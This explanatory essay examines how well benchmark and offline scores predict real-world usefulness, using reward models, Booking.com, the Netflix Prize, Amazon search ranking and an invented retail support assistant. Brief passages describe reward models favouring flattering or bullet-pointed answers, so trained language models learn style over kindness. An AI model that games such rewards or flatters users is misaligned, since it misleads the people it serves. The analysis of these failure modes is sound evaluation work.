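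Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to correct choices made for bad reasons, which accounted for 37% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 20% of Qwen3-14B's. In their example, someone is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model prefers the kinder of two replies because it has bullet points. A language model trained on such choices may learn to add bullet points rather than be kind. This explanation is plausible, but another AI model judged which reasons were bad. Qwen3-14B may also have had an advantage because it belongs to the same family as the language model it was training.

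*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that larger reward models produced better language models. Scores on RewardBench tracked the overall quality of reward models, but a higher score did not necessarily lead to better results on a chat benchmark after training. A smaller reward model raised scores on that benchmark mainly by making answers longer.

Some benchmarks do predict the results of RLHF. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduced a benchmark whose scores explained more than 60% of the variation in results across 17 reward models, compared with less than 10% for an older multilingual benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores predict results in both best-of-N sampling and RLHF better than other benchmarks do. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores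 on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training, and proposed a replacement benchmark.

All of these comparisons come from researchers presenting a new benchmark, and the correlation depends on which tasks they use to judge the trained models. Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy score by giving more weight to errors that do more harm in training. The new scores usually predicted the trained models' results better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. A short training run with the developer's own language model is therefore safer evidence than any leaderboard.

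Even a reward model that works perfectly in best-of-N sampling is only as good as the preferences it predicts. If people give flattering answers the most thumbs-up, it will pick the most flattering of the N candidates.

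## How well do test scores predict results in use, and how can usefulness be measured?

Scores on reward benchmarks are only a rough guide to how good a language model will be after training. Companies with large websites have studied a similar problem for years because they can easily run A/B tests on their visitors. Their results show how well offline evaluation, which scores a system on stored data, predicts what happens in use.

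### Booking.com's experiments

The travel site Booking.com uses about 150 machine learning models, for example to guess whether someone is planning a family trip or to choose which reviews to show. It measures their value in randomized trials. In *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez report that projects using machine learning tended to earn more than the company's other successful projects.

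They also looked at 23 comparisons between a new model and an old one. The offline score was AUC for models that classify and mean reciprocal rank for models that rank. Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 point if the right item comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. Most of the new models had better offline scores, but the size of the improvement had almost no relation to the change in the share of visitors who booked. Data Science Central's *Surprise* gives the correlation as −0.1.

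With only 23 comparisons, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.3 would fit this result (a 90% confidence interval, calculated here). Noise in the live results also weakens any measured correlation. If half of the variation in those results were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35. Even 0.35 is above the interval, so a strong relationship at Booking.com is unlikely.

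Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons why a better model may not increase bookings. A product that has improved for years may have little left to gain. Very accurate predictions can also unsettle customers. Some models learn to increase something that is easy to count but matters less than bookings. One recommended hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked on them, presumably to compare, but so many near-identical choices overwhelmed them and fewer booked. A better model may also be slower, and when the company deliberately made its site about 30% slower, it lost about 0.5% of its conversions.

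Another reason is that a new model usually gives the same output as the old one. Suppose it changes what 5% of visitors see and raises bookings among them by 4%. Total bookings rise by only 0.2%, which is hard to detect. Bernardi and colleagues therefore compare only visitors for whom the two models' outputs differ. The number of people a trial needs is proportional to 1/(effect)². The effect among these visitors is 20 times as large, so the trial needs 1/400 as many people. Only one visitor in 20 qualifies, so the trial needs a twentieth of the traffic it would otherwise require.

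### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make its predictions of members' film ratings 10% more accurate. It measured accuracy by the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Amatriain, then at Netflix, explains in *Big & Personal* that the company wanted better recommendations and chose this error as a substitute that was easier to measure.

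In the first year of the Netflix Prize, the leading team worked more than 2,000 hours and improved accuracy by 8.43% with a combination of 107 algorithms. Netflix adapted the two best algorithms to handle 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and put both into use. The remaining 1.6 percentage points needed to reach the contest's 10% target took two more years, and the winning entry blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of that entry's new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

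Netflix had also become less interested in predicting ratings. It now streamed video and could see what members played, browsed and searched for. Its home page had to offer titles that somebody in the household would want to watch, and choosing them meant considering variety, freshness and popularity as well as predicted ratings. Noise in the ratings also limits how accurately they can be predicted, and Amatriain notes that the prize's target was fairly close to that limit.

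The Netflix Prize shows that the last part of an improvement in accuracy can take far more effort than it is worth. Accuracy was not worthless, though, since the two early algorithms were still in use in 2013.

### Ranking models, forecasting gains and showing a benefit

People use test scores to claim that one model is better than another, that it is better by a certain amount, or that using it is better than not using it. A score can support one of these claims but not the others. The table gives invented test scores for three models and the minutes each saves per task at three offices.

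| Model | Test score | Office 1 | Office 2 | Office 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| B | 80% | 6 | 9 | −5 |
| C | 70% | 2 | 1 | −9 |

The test ranks the models correctly at every office. At Office 1, ten more points on the test always save four more minutes. At Office 2, switching from model C to B saves eight minutes and switching from B to A saves one, so the score does not predict the size of the gain. At Office 3, ten points again make a four-minute difference, but all three models waste time, so the office should use none of them.

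#### Ranking

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He thinks they have serious faults but have driven progress. *Position* (2025), an article arguing for tests designed specifically for AI, summarizes his case: when researchers recreated the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking did not. Researchers can use a benchmark to learn which method is better even if its percentages apply to no other set of images.

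*Position* adds that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Language models from different companies are trained on different data, and their rankings can change from one test to another. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, gave 35 model configurations routine office tasks, such as extracting figures from spreadsheets and databases. Rankings on traditional benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones. The study left out most of the leading commercial models, and Roig's employer, Kamiwaza, is promoting the new benchmark. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, did not necessarily do better in LMArena's user votes. Both studies compared one substitute for usefulness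 with another, and neither measured whether anyone's work improved.

Online shops have better evidence because they can count purchases. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of models for ranking Amazon's search results. For each pair, they mixed the two models' rankings into a single list and recorded which model's products people bought. The difference was statistically significant in 101 pairs, and the most accurate offline metrics predicted the better-selling model in 97% of these.

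Those scores rewarded a model for ranking products that customers had bought near the top, so they measured nearly the same thing as the live test. Wang and colleagues also tried scores based on each product's estimated probability of purchase, corrected for its position on the page. These scores picked the live test's winner only 66% to 78% of the time, even though they were slightly better at finding statistically significant differences between models.

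Amazon's result may not be typical. The 2019 review *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* found that in most studies that tested recommendation methods both offline and with users, the most accurate method offline was not the most successful with users. It recommends checking this relationship separately for each business.

#### Forecasting the size of a gain

Amazon's result is consistent with Booking.com's, because picking the winner is easier than forecasting how much it will win by. Forecasts of the size of a gain do sometimes work. *A Smart Instant Book Filter Model based on Dual-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes a filter meant to increase instant bookings without reducing total bookings. In live tests, the percentage changes in both were proportional to the changes in the offline scores. A company that has estimated such a ratio from past experiments can use it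 to forecast the next gain, at least while its product and customers stay much the same.

#### Showing a benefit

A ranking of models cannot show that any of them is worth using, because it does not compare them with using no model. When a new model passes an offline test, the chance that it would help users depends partly on the base rate, the share of all new models that would help. That share may be low. According to InfoQ (2026), Booking.com has run about 150,000 experiments of all kinds, and fewer than a quarter succeeded. Suppose that a quarter of new models would help users, and that 80% of these and 30% of the rest pass an offline test. Of 100 new models, 20 helpful ones and 22.5 others would pass on average, so a model that passes would have only a 47% chance of helping.

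### Choosing what to measure

The Amazon scores best predicted the live test's results when both measured almost the same thing. This is a matter of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what people take it to measure. Mondal and Bhardwaj reviewed 28 cases in which AI systems did well on tests but disappointed in use, and identified three recurring failures of evaluation.

Proxy displacement occurs when an easy measure replaces the real goal. In one study, for example, coding systems with high benchmark scores produced security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of their solutions. Temporal collapse occurs when evaluators mistake performance at one moment for lasting ability, as when students finish more exercises with a chatbot but can't solve similar problems later. Distributional concealment occurs when an average hides the subsets of cases on which a system fails.

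Mondal and Bhardwaj propose listing the people a system affects and their goals, choosing valid measures for each goal, working out how the system could change people's behavior, and then measuring results over time. They apply this to an invented coding assistant for 5,000 engineers, which scores 89% on a benchmark and helps them finish tickets 32% faster. A company that looked only at those figures would buy it. Under the proposed method, the company would also check whether junior engineers still learn, how much work the assistant creates for security engineers, and whether the people who use the software notice any improvement.

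The 28 cases came from a search for failures, so they can't show how often good scores mislead. The proposed method also relies partly on simulated users, who often behave differently from real ones. But its first stage costs little and can prevent an expensive trial that measures the wrong outcome.

### A sequence of measurement

Developers and buyers can combine these methods by starting with the cheap ones and continuing only while the results justify it.

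| Step | Problems it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the decision and the alternative | A system that is aimed at the wrong goal or that nobody needs | A few meetings |
| Score on local data with the real base rate | Too many false alarms, weak slices | Labeling past cases |
| Run silently beside current practice | Missing data, slow answers, recent changes | Grading and some weeks of delay |
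| Test with real users | Outputs that people misread or ignore, extra work | Staff time and some risk to users |
| Run a randomized trial or staged rollout | No benefit over current practice | Weeks to years, during which some people go without the system |
| Monitor after release | Changes in cases, users or the system | Continued grading |

*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 studies of language models in medicine, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

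During a silent run, users don't see the system's output, so it can't change the outcomes that evaluators compare it with, as a live sepsis alert can. But a silent run can't show how people would respond to the output, so a test with real users comes next. That test can be small because its purpose is to find faults in the workflow before an expensive trial measures their effect.

In a staged rollout, such as the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts, everyone eventually gets the system, and evaluators can randomly choose which wards, offices or regions get it first. This design suits systems that a whole team has to adopt together, but analysts have to separate the system's effect from other changes over time.

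### An invented example: a support assistant

Suppose 100,000 customers contact a retailer each month with one question each. Staff time costs $0.50 a minute. Staff spend four minutes on each of 60,000 simple questions and nine minutes on each of 40,000 hard ones, which costs $300,000 a month. They answer 1% of the simple questions wrongly. A wrong answer costs the retailer an average of $20 in refunds, repeat contacts and lost customers.

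A vendor charges $0.20 per question for an assistant that answers some customers and passes the rest to staff. In the vendor's tests, the assistant answered 60% of questions itself and got 95% of those right. The vendor promises that it will save 60% of staff costs, which would leave $160,000 a month in savings after the fee.

**A measure of usefulness should specify the decision and the alternative.** For each question, the retailer must either send the assistant's answer or pass the question to staff. Passing a simple question to staff costs $2.20 on average: $2.00 for their time plus $0.20 for a 1% risk of a $20 error. Sending the assistant's answer costs an average of $20 times the probability that it is wrong, so sending is cheaper if that probability is below 11%. For a payment dispute in which an error costs $200, the same calculation gives a limit of 2%.

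The retailer scores the assistant on its own data, using 2,000 randomly chosen questions from the past year. The vendor's figures are correct, but the assistant answers the simple questions, so it saves $120,000 of staff time instead of $180,000. It also makes 3,000 errors a month on questions where staff would have made 600, and the extra errors cost $48,000. After the $20,000 fee, the expected benefit is $52,000.

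If a check takes a minute and a half and catches 60% of errors, having staff check all 60,000 answers before they go out would cost the retailer $45,000 and prevent 1,800 errors, which would have cost $36,000. Checking is worthwhile only for answers with more than about a 6% chance of being wrong, and only if the assistant's confidence scores can identify them.

In a four-week silent run, staff answer every question while the assistant writes answers that no customer sees. Graders check 1,000 of the answers it would have sent and find 5.5% wrong, partly because some questions are about a product launched after the stored questions were collected. The extra errors reduce the expected benefit to $46,000 a month, plus or minus $17,000 because the 5.5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

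A few hundred real customers then test the assistant for two weeks. When it passes a question on, staff spend half a minute reading the conversation, which would cost $10,000 a month in full use. About 4% of the customers it answers ask for a person anyway, and each takes five minutes of staff time, which would cost another $6,000 a month. The expected benefit is now $30,000 a month, or $0.30 per customer.

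**Run a randomized trial.** Chance decides which customers get the assistant, and the retailer adds up all the costs of each customer over the next month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a trial needs approximately

customers per group = 16 × (standard deviation of cost / expected difference)²

If the standard deviation is $15, the trial needs 40,000 customers per group, which is most of a month's customers. If the assistant works as expected, withholding it from 40,000 people costs the retailer $12,000. Suppose the trial finds a saving of $0.25 per customer, with a 95% confidence interval from $0.04 to $0.46.

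| Evidence | Estimated benefit per month |
|---|---|
| Vendor's promise | $160,000 |
| Local data | $52,000 |
| Silent run | $46,000 |
| Test with real users | $30,000 |
| Randomized trial | $25,000 ($4,000 to $46,000) |

The vendor's accuracy figure was nearly right, but the benefit is less than a sixth of what the vendor promised. The retailer can be fairly confident that the assistant saves money, but it can't be sure how much. It benefits from the saving only if it pays for fewer staff hours or gives staff other useful work.

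The trial may also have missed part of the benefit. Both groups share the same staff, so when the assistant takes over simple questions, customers without it also wait less. A staged rollout across regional support centers would capture this effect if each center handled only its own customers. But with ten centers, the result would be less precise than with 80,000 individually assigned customers.

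After release, the retailer keeps sending a random 5% of customers straight to staff for comparison, and grades 500 of the assistant's answers each month. If the share of wrong answers rises from 5.5% to about 7.6%, the extra errors cancel the $25,000 benefit. Some faults show up before anyone grades the answers. Booking.com often can't check a prediction until after a trip, so it watches the distribution of each model's scores. A model that separates two classes well usually produces two clear peaks, and other shapes can indicate a defect. The retailer could similarly watch for sudden changes in the share of questions the assistant passes to staff.

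### Predicting which answers clinicians will reject

Monitoring can also help a hospital decide which outputs need extra care. Unell and colleagues studied a language model that answers clinicians' questions inside the medical records system of an academic medical center. Clinicians can rate each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict a thumbs-down before the language model began its answer, and retrained it weekly on new ratings.

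Over 19 weeks, the predictions had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.62 for predictions based only on the text of the question. Knowing the clinician's profession and department and which language model would answer therefore improved the predictions. This makes sense if nurses and surgeons want different things from an answer to the same question. A benchmark that scores every answer by one standard can't detect such differences.

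The predictions are still fairly weak. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule that never predicts a rejection. Unell and colleagues also report a setting that catches 99% of rejections. Flagging every question would catch 100%, so this figure means little without the number of false alarms. At a stricter setting, 88% of the flagged questions led to a rejection. The hospital could send these flagged questions to a person or add extra checks.

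Clinicians rated only 1.6% of the 74,729 interactions, and 878 of the ratings were usable. Residents used the system often but rarely rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more often, so the ratings may not represent most users. Like other user ratings, a thumbs-down measures disapproval rather than harm, since a clinician may reject a correct answer because it is too long.

### Objections to measuring outcomes

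**Trials can take years, while models change within months.** MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, assigned its first women in 2021 and published its full results in 2026. By the time a trial like that ends, hospitals may be able to buy better software. Trials can be much faster when outcomes arrive soon, and Booking.com has had more than 1,000 experiments running at once. Some findings also still hold when the model changes. A new model would not change how long the retailer's staff take to read a conversation, so the retailer would mainly need to measure the new error rate. The permanent 5% comparison group would then show whether the benefit had lasted.

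Quick trials cannot measure rare or delayed harms, such as whether this year's model prevents deaths over the next decade. A hospital then has to choose between waiting and using the system on weaker evidence. That choice should depend on how serious the possible harm is and whether anyone could detect and reverse it.

**Outcomes are hard to compare across sites.** A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but a system's benefit depends on where people use it. If another retailer had the same customers and assistant but paid staff $0.20 a minute, it would lose about $32,000 a month by using the assistant. A trial that reported only the first retailer's saving would mislead the second. If the trial also reported the error rates, the minutes saved, the share of questions passed on and the cost of an error, the second retailer could estimate its own saving or loss. Mondal and Bhardwaj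 want shared reporting standards for AI deployments, like those for clinical trials in medicine.

**People can game any outcome that becomes a target.** If the retailer paid its vendor according to the share of questions that never reached staff, the vendor could increase that share by making it harder to reach a person. Tracking more than one outcome helps, whereas switching to benchmark scores would not, because people can game those too. For the instant booking filter, some settings chosen by human experts raised instant bookings more than the learned model did, but reduced total bookings by more than the company could accept. If the company had tracked only instant bookings, it would have chosen one of those settings.
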